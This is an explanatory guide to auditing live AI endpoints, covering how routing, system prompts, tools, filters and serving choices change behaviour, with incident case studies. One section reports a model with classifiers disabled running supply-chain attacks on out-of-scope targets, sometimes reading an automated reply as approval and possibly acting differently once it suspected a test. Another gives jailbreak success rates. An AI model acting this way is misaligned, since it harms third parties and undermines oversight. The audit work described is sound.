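# Auditing a live AI endpoint with its real system prompt and tools

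## What runs behind a live AI endpoint

A language model is stored as a large file of numbers, called weights. Few users of an AI product ever handle that file. They use an endpoint, the network address through which people or programs send requests to a running AI system and get its replies. A good deal of other software sits between the endpoint and the weights. *RADE* (2026), a proposal for deciding how much effort a deployed system should spend on each request, lists what an answer may depend on besides the model: retrieved documents, a memory store, a tool call, a routing decision, a safety policy and sometimes a person who reviews uncertain cases.

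*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) defines an audit as the systematic evaluation of a system, often against criteria fixed in advance. An auditor might check whether a chatbot gives out dangerous instructions, or whether it behaves as its maker's published test results suggest. The auditor can run these checks on the live service or, if the weights are available, on a copy on their own machines. People tend to describe both as testing "the model", although the live service and the copy are different objects.

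A live system involves several parties. Providers, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, develop models and offer them as a service. Hosts, such as Together AI and Groq, serve models that others developed. In *Silent Updates*, a study of what companies disclose about changes to deployed models, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) count Google as both, since it develops Gemini and also runs Vertex AI, a platform that serves other developers' models too. Other businesses buy access from a provider or host and build products on it. Cen and Alur divide auditors into internal auditors, who belong to the organisation under audit, external auditors, whom it hires, and third-party auditors, such as regulators and journalists, whom it does not hire.

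### The path of one request

A customer using the assistant on a pharmacy chain's website might ask whether her prescription has shipped and whether she can take it with ibuprofen. The chain's server forwards her message to the provider's endpoint, along with the name of a model, a list of tools the model may call, and the system prompt, the standing instructions that the operator places before the user's messages.

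The provider's software first works out which model the name refers to. The name may be either a snapshot, which is one fixed version of a model, or an alias, which the provider can later point to a new version. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* gives `claude-sonnet-4-5` as an alias for the most recent dated snapshot of that version, such as `claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929`. Anthropic dropped the dates from the 4.6 generation on, so a name like `claude-sonnet-4-6` is itself a snapshot. An auditor therefore cannot tell an alias from a snapshot by the form of the name alone.

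A router may then choose among several models. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), GPT-5 at its launch consisted of a fast model, a slower reasoning model, and a router that chose between them based on the type and complexity of the conversation, the need for tools, and the user's stated intent ("think hard about this"). OpenAI kept training the router on signals such as users switching models by hand. Once a user reached a usage limit, smaller versions took over. Two people who sent the same prompt at the same time could therefore get answers from different models. The model can also change mid-conversation. Willison (2025) quotes Nick Turley, then head of ChatGPT, on a test in which OpenAI routed individual messages on sensitive or emotional topics to another model.

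Next the software assembles the text that the model will read. Anthropic's *Define tools* explains that when a customer supplies tools, the service builds a special system prompt from the tool definitions, the tool settings and any system prompt the customer wrote. The pharmacy's own instructions are only part of that final system prompt.

An input filter also examines the request. Often this is a classifier, a smaller AI system that detects requests in a forbidden or restricted area. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* describes what happens on several current Claude models when a classifier declines a request. The developer gets an ordinary successful response marked as a refusal, usually with a category such as "cyber" or "bio". If the developer has asked for fallback, the service instead passes the request to another model and names that model in the response. Routing then happens after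 the filter, so the order of steps given here is a simplification. For about an hour after a fallback, later turns of the conversation can go directly to the fallback model. An auditor who asks twenty questions in one conversation may get the first few answers from one model and the rest from another, and has to read the response fields to find out.

Filters can also depend on who is asking. OpenAI tells users that extra checks on cybersecurity and biology requests may depend on the account's recent activity. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* describes account-level checks for GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, and a vetting programme that affected accounts could join to regain access. Because an auditor asks an unusually high proportion of alarming questions, the auditor's account may not be treated like a customer's.

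The model now processes the assembled text and computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Sampling software draws one token and appends it to the text, and the process repeats. A setting called temperature controls how often the draw departs from the most likely token. A service can keep the model's weights as 16-bit numbers or save memory by rounding them to 8 or 4 bits, which is called quantization. Quantization shifts the probabilities a little. If this changes a token early in a reply, the model continues from different text. *Ventor-QTest* (2026), a work on verifying hosted models, cites studies in which quantization affected task accuracy.

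To learn whether the prescription has shipped, the model needs a tool. It cannot run anything itself. Anthropic's *How tool use works* sets out the cycle:

1. The pharmacy's software sends the message and the tool definitions.
2. The model returns a structured block with the name of a tool and its arguments, here an order lookup, and stops.
3. The pharmacy's software runs the lookup.
4. It sends a new request with the conversation so far and the result of the lookup.
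5. The cycle repeats until the model stops for some reason other than a tool call, normally because it has written its answer.

The scaffold is the software around a model. It supplies the prompt and tools, runs the tool calls and returns the results to the model. Each round trip is a new request, so one customer question can travel the whole path several times. But Anthropic runs a few tools, including web search and code execution, on its own servers, where several searches may take place before the pharmacy's software receives anything.

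The output filter runs last. On the Claude models with classifiers, a refusal can arrive after the model has produced part of its reply. Whatever the content, the next step depends on whether the developer requested streaming, in which text arrives as the model produces it. If so, the fallback model continues from the partial text. Otherwise, the service drops the partial text and the fallback model answers without access to it.

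### The same model loaded from a file

When an auditor runs a model file (stored weights that anyone who has them can load and run), these steps happen only if the auditor arranges them. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) describes such a setup fairly fully. The researchers loaded six additional open-weight models, whose developers have published the weights, on a computing cluster at Princeton. They ran one family on version 0.25.0 of vLLM, a program for running language models, and the others on version 0.19.0. They kept Qwen's weights at the 8-bit precision its developers had supplied and Nemotron's at 16-bit, capped the context at 8,192 tokens, and switched off Qwen's "thinking" mode, in which the model writes out reasoning before its answer. For control runs, they left out the system message. Each model received the same 50 items under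 73 conditions, for a total of 3,650 cases.

| Element | Live endpoint | Model file on the auditor's machine |
|---|---|---|
| Version | Provider or host resolves the name | Auditor picks an exact file |
| Routing | A router may choose another model | None |
| System prompt | Business or provider writes it; the service may add to it | Auditor writes one or omits it |
| Tools | Business or provider runs them on real data | Auditor builds substitutes or does without |
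| Filters | Provider or host runs them, often per account | None, unless the auditor adds some |
| Precision and sampling | Provider or host sets the precision; the customer may control some sampling settings | Auditor sets both |

The served configuration is everything besides the weights that shapes a live reply, including all the other items in the table. The advantage of the right-hand column is control. The Princeton set-up can be described in a paragraph, and another group with the same files and hardware could repeat it, which is rarely true of a commercial service.

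A host begins in the same position as these researchers. It takes a published model file, makes its own choices on every row, and puts the result behind an endpoint. Demand for this is strong because large open models are expensive to run: *Ventor-QTest* cites the official guide for Kimi K2, in which the smallest installation for the 8-bit weights at a context of 128,000 tokens takes 16 graphics processors. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, drew on three months of traffic and measurements from AI Ping, their own company's measurement service. Of the 29 suppliers it listed at the end of 2025, 23 offered DeepSeek-V3/R1. They propose to treat each offering as a separate "service object",

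$$S = (v, p, \pi, W, C, L, R, t),$$

where $v$ is the label of the model version, $p$ the supplier, $\pi$ the protocol through which programs talk to it, $W$ the length of context it accepts in practice, $C$ the price, $L$ the distribution of speed and delay, $R$ the reliability and $t$ the time of measurement. The $t$ matters to an auditor, since the same address can hold a different object next month. But the formula comes from people interested in cost and speed, and it has no separate term for filters or for precision, although Li and colleagues mention both as things that vary between suppliers. Abraham and Bucknall give instances. Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service applies content filtering by default that OpenAI's own endpoint lacks, and Together AI publishes the precision at which it serves the open model gpt-oss-120b while Groq does not.

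### Three layers of change

A deployed system also changes after launch, and Abraham and Bucknall sort the changes by where they occur.

At the model layer, the weights change through further training, distillation (training a smaller model to imitate a larger one) or quantization. DeepSeek, for example, moved `deepseek-chat` to a new model, DeepSeek V2.5, but kept the name for the sake of existing customers. This scheme places quantization at the model layer because it rewrites the stored numbers, though for an auditor it is another serving choice that a host may make without changing the model's name.

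The system layer includes system prompts, classifiers, retrieval, tool access, routing and the amount of computation allowed per answer. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* announced a retrained biology classifier for Claude Fable 5. In Anthropic's own testing, the new classifier cut biology-related fallbacks to a weaker model by about 85%. Anyone who had measured in July how often Fable 5 declined harmless medical questions would have had to measure again. The model's name would not have shown the change, because Anthropic promises to keep the weights fixed under a given model ID but says that the router, safety classifiers and sampling logic around them can change.

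Changes at the surface layer include differences between ways of reaching a model, such as a chat app and an API, and switches from one model to another mid-session. With Fable 5, for example, Anthropic's Claude apps automatically switch to another model for flagged messages by default, but developers who call the model through the API have to request this. By default, the same flagged question therefore gets an answer from a weaker model in the app and a bare refusal through the API.

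### What sits on the user's machine and what does not

How much of this an outsider can observe depends largely on where the software runs. A coding agent such as Anthropic's Claude Code runs on the user's own computer and sends out its instructions and tool definitions with each request, so whoever controls the computer can read them. A public repository contains the parts of Claude Code's system prompt, 27 descriptions of built-in tools and the prompts for its subagents, and is updated for each version of the program, according to *claude-code-system-prompts*, an entry in Ecosyste.ms' index of open-source software. An auditor of such an agent can save the exact text in use on the day of the test and log every tool call the program runs and every result it sends back.

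For the Claude chat apps, the auditor depends on what Anthropic publishes. Anthropic's *System prompts* gives one version of the core prompt for current models, the one used in some chats with web search turned off. The pharmacy's assistant is a third case. Its prompt is stored on the pharmacy's server, where the customer can't see it, but the pharmacy could share it.

The provider or host always runs the router and classifiers and sets the precision. Abraham and Bucknall left routing out of their measurements because no provider in their sample disclosed in its responses which route a request had taken. Anthropic's fallback notices are a partial exception because they name the model that answered after a refusal, but Anthropic does not publish the default routing rules for each model. Even a complete record of what Claude Code sends omits part of the model's input, because Anthropic's servers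 build their own prompt around the tool definitions.

### Three kinds of access

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) supplies the usual terms for what an auditor is allowed to do. With black-box access, the auditor can design inputs, send them and study the outputs. Cen and Alur compare this to the ordinary use of ChatGPT and consider it the minimum for an audit, while Casper and colleagues consider it too little. Black-box testing of a live endpoint has the great advantage of exercising the whole path at once, but it makes the parts hard to tell apart. If the pharmacy's assistant declines to discuss ibuprofen, the cause may be the model's training, a line in the system prompt or a filter, and the auditor can't tell which from the refusal unless it carries a label.

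White-box access covers the weights, the activations (the intermediate values the model computes on the way to an output), the gradients (which show how a small change in the weights or the input would change the result) and the ability to train the model further. Casper and colleagues define it as full access to "the system", but the items they list concern the model. An auditor who has only a deployed model's weights knows nothing about its router or its filters. There are many levels of access between black-box and white-box, such as seeing the probabilities from which the service samples. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) includes the ability to switch safety classifiers on and off even at the lowest of its four levels of assurance, and that ability would settle part of the ibuprofen question in two requests.

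Outside-the-box access means access to information about how the developer built the system and how it runs, including documentation, source code, training data, deployment details, internal test results and usage logs. Of these, only usage logs record what the live system did with real users, but they are also full of private conversations. OpenMined's *How to audit an AI model owned by someone else (part 1)* describes one way to let an auditor analyze these logs. The owner gives the auditor mock logs, the auditor writes analysis code using them, and the owner reviews the code. If the owner approves it, the code runs on the real logs and the auditor downloads only the result.

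## Why results for a model file may not hold for the live system

An auditor who tests a model file learns how the weights behave with one prompt, one numerical precision and one set of sampling settings. The results apply to the live service only to the extent that its configuration is similar, and the company can change that configuration at any time without changing the weights. The clearest evidence comes from companies that had to explain publicly why their own products went wrong.

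### Two changes to Grok's instructions

On May 14, 2025, Grok, the xAI chatbot that answers users' posts on the social network X, began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* gives the example of a question about a baseball player's salary. In a statement quoted in VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*, xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" to Grok's prompt, made at about 3:15 that morning, Pacific time, which directed it to give a specific response on a political topic. Users noticed the problem, according to heise's *Manipulation of the system prompt*, and it stopped after a few hours. xAI took more than a day to explain it and did not say how an unauthorised person had gained access to the prompt. The company promised a round-the-clock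 monitoring team and began publishing Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code.

No test of the weights could have revealed this, because the instruction was not in them. An auditor with the altered prompt could have reproduced the behaviour, but that prompt was in use for only a few hours.

The July incident is harder to classify. At about 11 p.m. on July 7, xAI updated code upstream of the bot, which brought old instructions back into use. Over the next 16 hours, Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI's staff saw the replies on the morning of July 8. According to the statement in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), they then ran ablations, removing parts of the instructions and watching what changed. They blamed three lines, which told Grok not to fear offending "people who are politically correct", to reflect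 the tone and context of the post, and to reply like a human and keep things engaging. With these lines in place, Grok tended to continue in the direction of the existing thread, even when it contained hate speech. An auditor who had the right prompt but sent single questions outside a thread could have missed the problem.

xAI called the cause "independent of the underlying language model", in a post that iHeart's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025) reprints. There is some reason to doubt this. On July 12 Elon Musk, who owns xAI, wrote that he had spent several hours trying to solve the problem with the system prompt, but that there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level", as Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler* (2025) records. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive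 things on X?*, also thought that training had probably played a role, and noted that xAI had changed the published prompt over the July 4 weekend to tell Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. If they are right, a test of the weights could have given some warning, by measuring how readily the model takes up an extremist tone when the prompt and the thread invite it. It still could not have shown that the old instructions went live on the night of July 7.

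### Routing and hardware faults

Output can also change when the weights and prompt stay the same. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three bugs that made Claude's answers worse in August and September 2025.

A routing error lasted the longest. From August 5, some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers that Anthropic had configured for an upcoming, much longer context window. This affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first. On August 29, a routine change to load balancing (how requests are spread over servers) increased the share, which reached 16% in the worst hour, on August 31. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code in this period had at least one message misrouted. The share was much lower on other companies' platforms, peaking at 0.18% on Amazon Bedrock and staying below 0.0004% on Google's Vertex AI. Anthropic deployed a fix on September 4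 and finished rolling it out two weeks later.

These shares affect how many requests an audit needs. At 0.8%, an auditor who sent 100 independent requests would have had about a 55% chance of reaching a wrong server at least once, since $1 - 0.992^{100} \approx 0.55$. Requests in the same conversation were not independent, because Anthropic's routing was "sticky" and follow-up messages usually went to the same server as the first. One long test conversation would probably have looked either normal throughout or degraded throughout.

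The other two bugs came from the software that runs Claude on TPUs, Google's AI chips. On August 25, Anthropic deployed a misconfiguration that occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that rarely fit the context, so an English answer might contain a Thai word. The problem lasted until August 28 for Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 and until September 2 for Sonnet 4.

The remaining bug was in how the software picked the next token. Anthropic's models compute probabilities as 16-bit numbers, but the compiler, which translates code into instructions for the chip, could convert some operations to 32 bits. Operations that should have identified the same token as most probable then gave different results, and sometimes that token was dropped. Anthropic had worked around one form of this in December 2024. In late August 2025 it rewrote the sampling code and removed the workaround, which exposed a deeper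 fault in a fast, approximate method for finding the most probable tokens. The method sometimes returned completely wrong results, but only for certain model configurations and batch sizes (how many requests a server handles together). The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. Anthropic confirmed the bug for Haiku 3.5 and rolled back the change for that model on September 4. It did the same for Opus 3 on September 12, after users reported matching problems.

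Users noticed the problems before Anthropic's evaluations detected them. Complaints began in early August, and Anthropic opened an investigation late that month. The evaluations missed the damage partly because Claude often recovers well from an isolated mistake, and Anthropic's privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. An auditor running a copy of the weights on ordinary graphics processors would have seen none of the three faults. Anthropic's remedy was to run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems.

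Anthropic's account is about the quality of answers. *SafeStart* (2026) gives controlled evidence that a serving choice can affect safety too. In many large models, called mixtures of experts, each layer contains many small sub-networks (the "experts"), and each token passes through only a few of them. A host can save computation by lowering that number without changing the weights. The experiment lowered the number for a model that normally uses eight and measured how often harmful requests succeeded. The requests came in three forms: plain, with an instruction not to use the language of refusal ("refusal suppression"), and with an instruction to begin the answer in a compliant way ("prefix injection").

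| Form of request | 8 experts | 6 | 4 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 1.27% | 1.27% | 2.54% | 31.57% |
| Refusal suppression | 9.96% | 5.72% | 3.18% | 34.75% |
| Prefix injection | 5.51% | 1.91% | 2.12% | 53.18% |

With two experts, the model's resistance collapsed. The model had also started to break down in general, with 67 degenerate outputs for the plain requests alone, so a host would probably notice the problem. The results with four or six experts are more awkward for an auditor, because both attacks worked less often than with the normal eight. A result from the full model could therefore overstate or understate the resistance of an installation that uses fewer experts, and only testing that installation would show which.

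### A product that got worse while the API did not

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026) again traced a run of complaints, this time about Claude Code, to three separate changes. None affected the API, and InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) adds that the weights were unaffected.

On March 4, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default "effort", which controls how long the model reasons before answering, from high to medium because long reasoning had sometimes made the program appear frozen. Anthropic explained the change in a dialog inside the product, so it was hardly a "silent update", a term Abraham and Bucknall use only for changes without public disclosure tied to a named version and date. Most users nevertheless kept the new default. Users soon found Claude Code less intelligent, and Anthropic reversed the change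 on April 7.

From March 26 to April 10, a bug deleted Claude's old reasoning on every turn after a user came back to a session that had been idle for more than an hour. Anthropic had meant to delete it only once, when the user returned. As the session continued, the model had less and less record of why it had chosen its earlier steps. The bug got past code reviews, automated tests and Anthropic's own use of the product. An auditor whose test sessions never sat idle for an hour would not have triggered the bug.

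The shortest episode, from April 16 to April 20, came from one instruction added to the system prompt. The instruction limited text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100 words unless the task needed more. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no loss. After the complaints, Anthropic removed lines of the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7.

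This case differs from the faults of 2025 in what an auditor would have had to test. A test of the model file would have missed all three changes, and so would a test of the API endpoint with the auditor's own scaffold. Only a test of the current version of Claude Code, with its prompt and defaults, would have covered what users had. Even then, a 3% drop on one evaluation is easy to mistake for noise, as Anthropic's weeks of clean results suggest.

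### Thirteen companies and four probes

These accounts exist because the companies chose to publish them. *The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), examines what an outsider can work out without such help. It reviews the public documentation of seven model developers and six hosts to see whether a user or evaluator could connect a published safety evaluation to the system in service. None of the 13 companies met the paper's criterion for a complete connection, which it calls a chain of custody. The documentation did not consistently provide a version label for what the developer had evaluated, an identifier in the API for what was being served, or a clear account of when a change in behaviour leads to a new evaluation or narrows an earlier safety claim. Abraham and Bucknall also found, with a different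 sample, that users could not connect published evaluations to the system they were using, although seven of the nine developers in that sample published quantitative safety results.

The ICML researchers also ran four small probes of deployed systems to illustrate why this matters.

- **Redirection without refusal.** A system can respond to a dangerous request by steering the user towards something safer, without ever refusing. A script that only counts refusals would score this as a failure, although the user got nothing harmful.
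- **The same model at different endpoints.** The researchers compared endpoints that serve DeepSeek V3, an open-weight model, and found that behaviour varied between them.
- **Language.** Within a single deployment, behaviour depended on the language of the request.
- **Time.** For 30 days they repeated queries with deterministic settings, which are meant to remove the randomness of sampling.

Together, the probes show that behaviour can vary with the type of response, the serving context, the language and the date. They are examples and don't estimate how often deployed systems vary.

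The researchers say they cannot cleanly attribute the differences to any particular mechanism because no public record links the deployed system to a specific evaluated one. If one DeepSeek V3 endpoint answers a dangerous request and another declines it, the hosts may have loaded different releases, rounded the weights to different precisions, added different system prompts or installed different filters. Separating these explanations would require changing one factor while holding the rest fixed, and a customer can do neither. A difference between languages could come from the model's training, in which case tests of the model file would find it too, or from a filter that works best in English. Abraham and Bucknall point out that deterministic settings reduce random variation within one snapshot but do not guarantee that the same snapshot will still be there next week.

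Asking a model about its instructions does not reliably reveal what the live system told it. *The name is not the model* compares two routes that serve a model under the same name. On one route, the model cited a numbered "STRICT REFUSAL" rule in about one in ten refusals, although the logged system prompt contained no such rule. This never happened on the other route. The model may have invented the rule, or a hidden layer of the service may have supplied it, and a caller cannot tell which.

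Sometimes a change to the live system is visible through the API. *Output Discipline Sets the Floor* (2026), a study of AI agents, used DeepSeek's `deepseek-v4-flash` endpoint. In August 2026 a trigger phrase shortened the model's reasoning, but in September the same phrase lengthened it, and the researchers never learned why. On September 19, the name in the API's replies changed to `deepseek-flash` and the old identifier disappeared from the list of models. This time the weights had apparently changed, since the new model was reportedly a stronger generation. The researchers archived the later measurements separately and dropped one planned comparison.

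### What a model file is better for

A model file provides the missing control, and the *SafeStart* experiment depended on it. The researchers could change only the number of experts, and they got 1.27% again when they reran the original model with the plain prompts in a different order. An auditor who has the weights and the pharmacy assistant's prompt can ask the ibuprofen question with and without each line of the prompt to find out whether one of the lines causes the refusal.

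An auditor can also send more requests to a model file than to a live service. To conclude with 95% confidence that a failure happens less than once in 10,000 requests, an auditor needs about 30,000 requests without a failure. On the auditor's own machines, this takes only computing time. On a live service, 30,000 alarming requests would cost money and could trigger account checks, and the system might change before the test finished.

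An auditor with the model file can also train the model further and look inside it, which helps predict how it will behave after its next update. *Hair-Trigger Alignment* argues, with a proof and experiments, that black-box tests, which use only a model's replies, cannot reliably determine whether it will stay aligned (safe and honest, for instance) once someone updates it. The auditor can apply an update to the file and test the result, though this covers only the updates the auditor thinks to try.

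Testing the whole system also makes results less precise. Anka Reuel, a researcher at Stanford University, told NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that there are more sources of variance each time an evaluation widens, from a model to a system to several interacting agents. "It's a mess," she said. The Anthropic cases support her point, since each bug affected a different slice of traffic and the complaints looked like random variation for weeks.

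### Capability with the safeguards off

Some questions are about the model itself, so tests that address them should exclude the safeguards. If a filter blocks every request for help with hacking, an auditor testing the live system learns little about what would happen if someone got past the filter or stole the weights. The auditor does not always need the model file for this, because a developer can give outsiders access to a version with the filters disabled. In an earlier exercise with GPT-5.6 Sol, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, disabled the model's cyber classifiers "to measure underlying capability", as OpenAI put it.

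In September 2026, AISI (2026) reported such a test of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's new flagship model. It ran the model before release, in a simulation, with the cyber classifiers off. A supply-chain attack plants malicious code in software that others rely on. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), Astra completed such an attack on targets outside the scope of its task in 29.2% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of its runs, and GPT-5.5 never did. Astra often asked for permission first and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, which it sometimes took as approval. Complete attacks still happened occasionally after AISI narrowed the written scope to a list of local systems.

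The firmest conclusion is that Astra can carry out such an attack from start to finish without the classifiers, and in this simulation it sometimes did so unasked. The 29.2% figure also depends on the scenario, the wording of the scope and the automated reply. It does not measure how often the public product attacks anyone, because OpenAI's standard safeguards are designed to block this behaviour. AISI's main reservation was that the model may have behaved differently after spotting signs of a simulation.

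Another test ranked the two models in the opposite order. OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 of its internal coding tasks and reports in Astra's system card that Astra drew roughly half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as Sol. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* gives the counts as 34 for Astra and 73 for Sol. Both results can be true, since Astra may behave better than Sol on ordinary coding work and worse when it could finish a task by carrying out an attack. Neither result can serve as a single rate of misbehaviour for Astra.

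A capability test can also understate what a model can do. In December 2026 AISI reported on Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences and no planted way in. GPT-6.2 Astra took control of it in all 12 attempts, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. AISI treats such results as a minimum, because better scaffolds, bigger budgets or human guidance could improve them. But Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists conditions that made the attack easier than it might be elsewhere: disabled safeguards, no human or AI team responding to the intrusion, and a router fault that gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. The result is therefore a minimum for the model only under those conditions. The UK's National Cyber Security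 Centre warned against reading it as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation.

A finding like this shows the developer how strong the safeguards need to be. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* says that Astra met the company's "Critical" threshold for cyber capability and that OpenAI strengthened its protections in response. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes these protections as layers: refusals that the model learned in training, classifiers around the model, and offline detection. The learned refusals are in the model's weights, but the classifiers and offline detection are not.

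### Matching the test to the question

Testing whether the layers hold requires attacking them together. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) did this with ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), CAISI found two software flaws but at first thought that the product's security measures made them useless to an attacker. It then combined the flaws with a way of hijacking the AI agent, and the attack worked about half the time. Neither the flaws nor the security measures were part of a model file.

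An auditor who wants to know what customers usually get needs requests like the ones customers send, along with the real system prompt and tools. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, a paper from OpenAI, notes that evaluations often use handcrafted or adversarial prompts that are likely to produce failures, so their failure rates may not reflect those in deployment.

To track changes over time, the auditor should keep the test set fixed and compare results item by item, because an average can hide individual failures. Han, Jung and Lee warn in *SURE* that an update can raise a model's overall safety score while bringing back failures that an earlier version had suppressed.

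| Audit question | Test that answers it | What the other kind of test would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Capability: what could the model do if its safeguards failed? | The model file, or a version with the safeguards off, with good tools and a generous budget | On the live system, a refusal or a filter can hide an ability |
| Safeguard strength: how hard is it to get past the protections? | Attacks on the released system with every filter and account check on | The model file contains only the refusals learned in training |
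| Product behaviour: what do users actually get? | Realistic requests to the live product, with its own prompt, tools and default settings | The model file lacks the product's instructions, routing and serving faults |
| Behaviour over time: is the system still what it was? | A fixed set of requests, repeated on the live system and dated | The model file stays the same, so it can only serve as a reference for comparison |

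## Recording the version and configuration being served

A result from a live system applies to the configuration that was running at the time. If the auditor did not record that configuration, nobody can repeat the test or tell whether a later result differs because the system changed. The record starts with the model's name, which is the easiest part to write down but can be uninformative.

### What a model's name settles

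Abraham and Bucknall followed the name `deepseek-chat` through DeepSeek's release notes. The name stayed the same from May 2024, but the model behind it changed over ten documented releases in nineteen months. An auditor who recorded only `deepseek-chat` would need the date of the test and DeepSeek's release notes to work out which model had answered. Other companies also reuse existing names for newer models. On Google's Vertex AI, the auto-updated alias of a Gemini model points to the latest stable version, and Groq sends requests for older Llama names to newer variants.

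A 2025 version of Anthropic's *Models overview* said that the company typically moved an alias to a new snapshot within a week of release, and it recommended dated names for products in use. If the product under audit uses an alias, the auditor can look up the model ID it points to with a request described in *Ein Modell abrufen*, a page of Anthropic's API reference. It makes sense to send this request before and after a test, since the alias can move in between.

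Even a snapshot's name identifies only the weights. Anthropic tells customers that an infrastructure update is the most likely cause of unexpected behaviour under a stable model ID. It calls these differences occasional and minor, but that description fits its retrained biology classifier for Fable 5 poorly. The name also varies by platform. Amazon Bedrock adds `anthropic.` to the start of Anthropic's model IDs, and sometimes a further prefix such as `us.` or `global.`, so the auditor should save the exact string.

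The auditor can ask the company for the rest of the served configuration, read what the company publishes, record what a client program sends, or infer parts of the configuration from the system's behaviour.

### Asking the company

In principle, an auditor could learn the most by asking. The pharmacy could hand over its system prompt and tool definitions, and the provider could add its own instructions, filter settings and routing rules. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI requires some of this from companies that sign it. Under Measure 7.1, which the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) quotes, signatories put the system prompt in a "Model Report". They also list the principles the model should follow, how it should rank conflicting instructions, and the topics on which it should refuse. The measure does not mention tool definitions, filters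 or routing.

The pharmacy can't hand over the text that the provider's servers add to its prompt, because it never sees that text. If a product also stores notes about each customer and adds them to the conversation, customers have different prompts, and the pharmacy's template doesn't exactly match any of them.

The auditor also has to trust that the document matches the system in use, and a company can get this wrong by accident. If an auditor had asked xAI for Grok's prompt on the night of July 7, 2025, when old instructions had come back into use unnoticed, the company might well have sent the wrong one.

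### Reading what the company publishes

Few companies publish their prompts. Of the nine companies in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026*, only Anthropic shared both a system prompt and a specification of how its models should behave. xAI released some prompts, OpenAI published only a specification, and the other six published neither.

Anthropic dates its prompts and keeps the old ones, so they can be used to track changes. The software developer Simon Willison built a public archive from them, with a program that checks for new versions once a day, and describes it in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics* (2026). Haiku 4.5, for example, has one prompt from October 15, 2025 and another from January 18, 2026. An auditor who tested Haiku 4.5 in the Claude app before and after the January date tested two configurations under one model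 name.

The archive also shows why two models can be hard to compare in the same app. When Anthropic replaced Fable 5 with Fable 5.1, it added a rule to the prompt against giving doses or production methods for illegal drugs, while still allowing Claude to describe overdose signs and dangerous interactions. If the newer model refuses more questions about drugs, the cause could be the new weights or the new rule. Running both models through the API with the same prompt would help separate these causes, because Anthropic does not apply its app prompts there.

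The published prompt is only part of the text the model receives. Anthropic does not publish the prompts for chats with web search on, or any for Claude Code or Cowork, another of its products. Willison noticed that the Fable 5.1 prompt no longer mentions a tool for ending abusive conversations, and asked the model about it. Claude's reply included detailed rules for the tool. According to the reply, the core prompt is followed by blocks of text that depend on which features are on, including memory, past chats, web search and file creation. A model's account of its own prompt isn't proof, but the published prompt does not contain these rules, so they must have come from somewhere else.

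xAI's record is patchier. By November 2025, its published prompts included prefixes that xAI inserts ahead of requests to Grok models through its API, according to the Future of Life Institute. An API customer who thought that their own prompt was the only one could learn otherwise from that file. But as Willison, in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, pointed out, one of the lines that xAI blamed for the July 2025 incident appears nowhere in the history of the published prompts. xAI was updating the collection by hand. Its fixes that month did appear there as separate changes, including one, which Willison (2025), in *15th July 2025*, quotes, that told Grok not to trust outside sources about its own identity. In September 2026, xAI's page on GitHub gave November 18, 2025 as the date of the last update to the prompts, so the collection can't contain any prompt that xAI introduced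 after that.

### Recording what a client sends

When the scaffold runs on the user's own computer, the auditor can get the prompt without the company's cooperation. The auditor can read it in the program's files or run the program through a proxy, which is software that logs traffic between the program and the network.

Mason (2026), in *Arbiter*, obtained the system prompts of three coding agents. He extracted Claude Code's 1,490-line prompt from the package that Anthropic distributes. The 298-line prompt for OpenAI's Codex CLI was a plain text file in a public repository. Google's Gemini CLI assembles its prompt from separate pieces of code each time it runs, and switches control which sections are included. Mason turned on every switch and got 245 lines. Those lines include everything the prompt can contain, but perhaps no user's session ever used exactly that text. A proxy log from a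 real session would be better evidence of what the model was sent.

Mason also logged 49 Claude Code sessions through a proxy over five days in March 2026. Sessions on the same version of the program had the same prompt except for a section on the environment, which gives the working directory, the date and the state of the user's code. If these sessions were typical, one capture per version is nearly enough to record the prompt itself.

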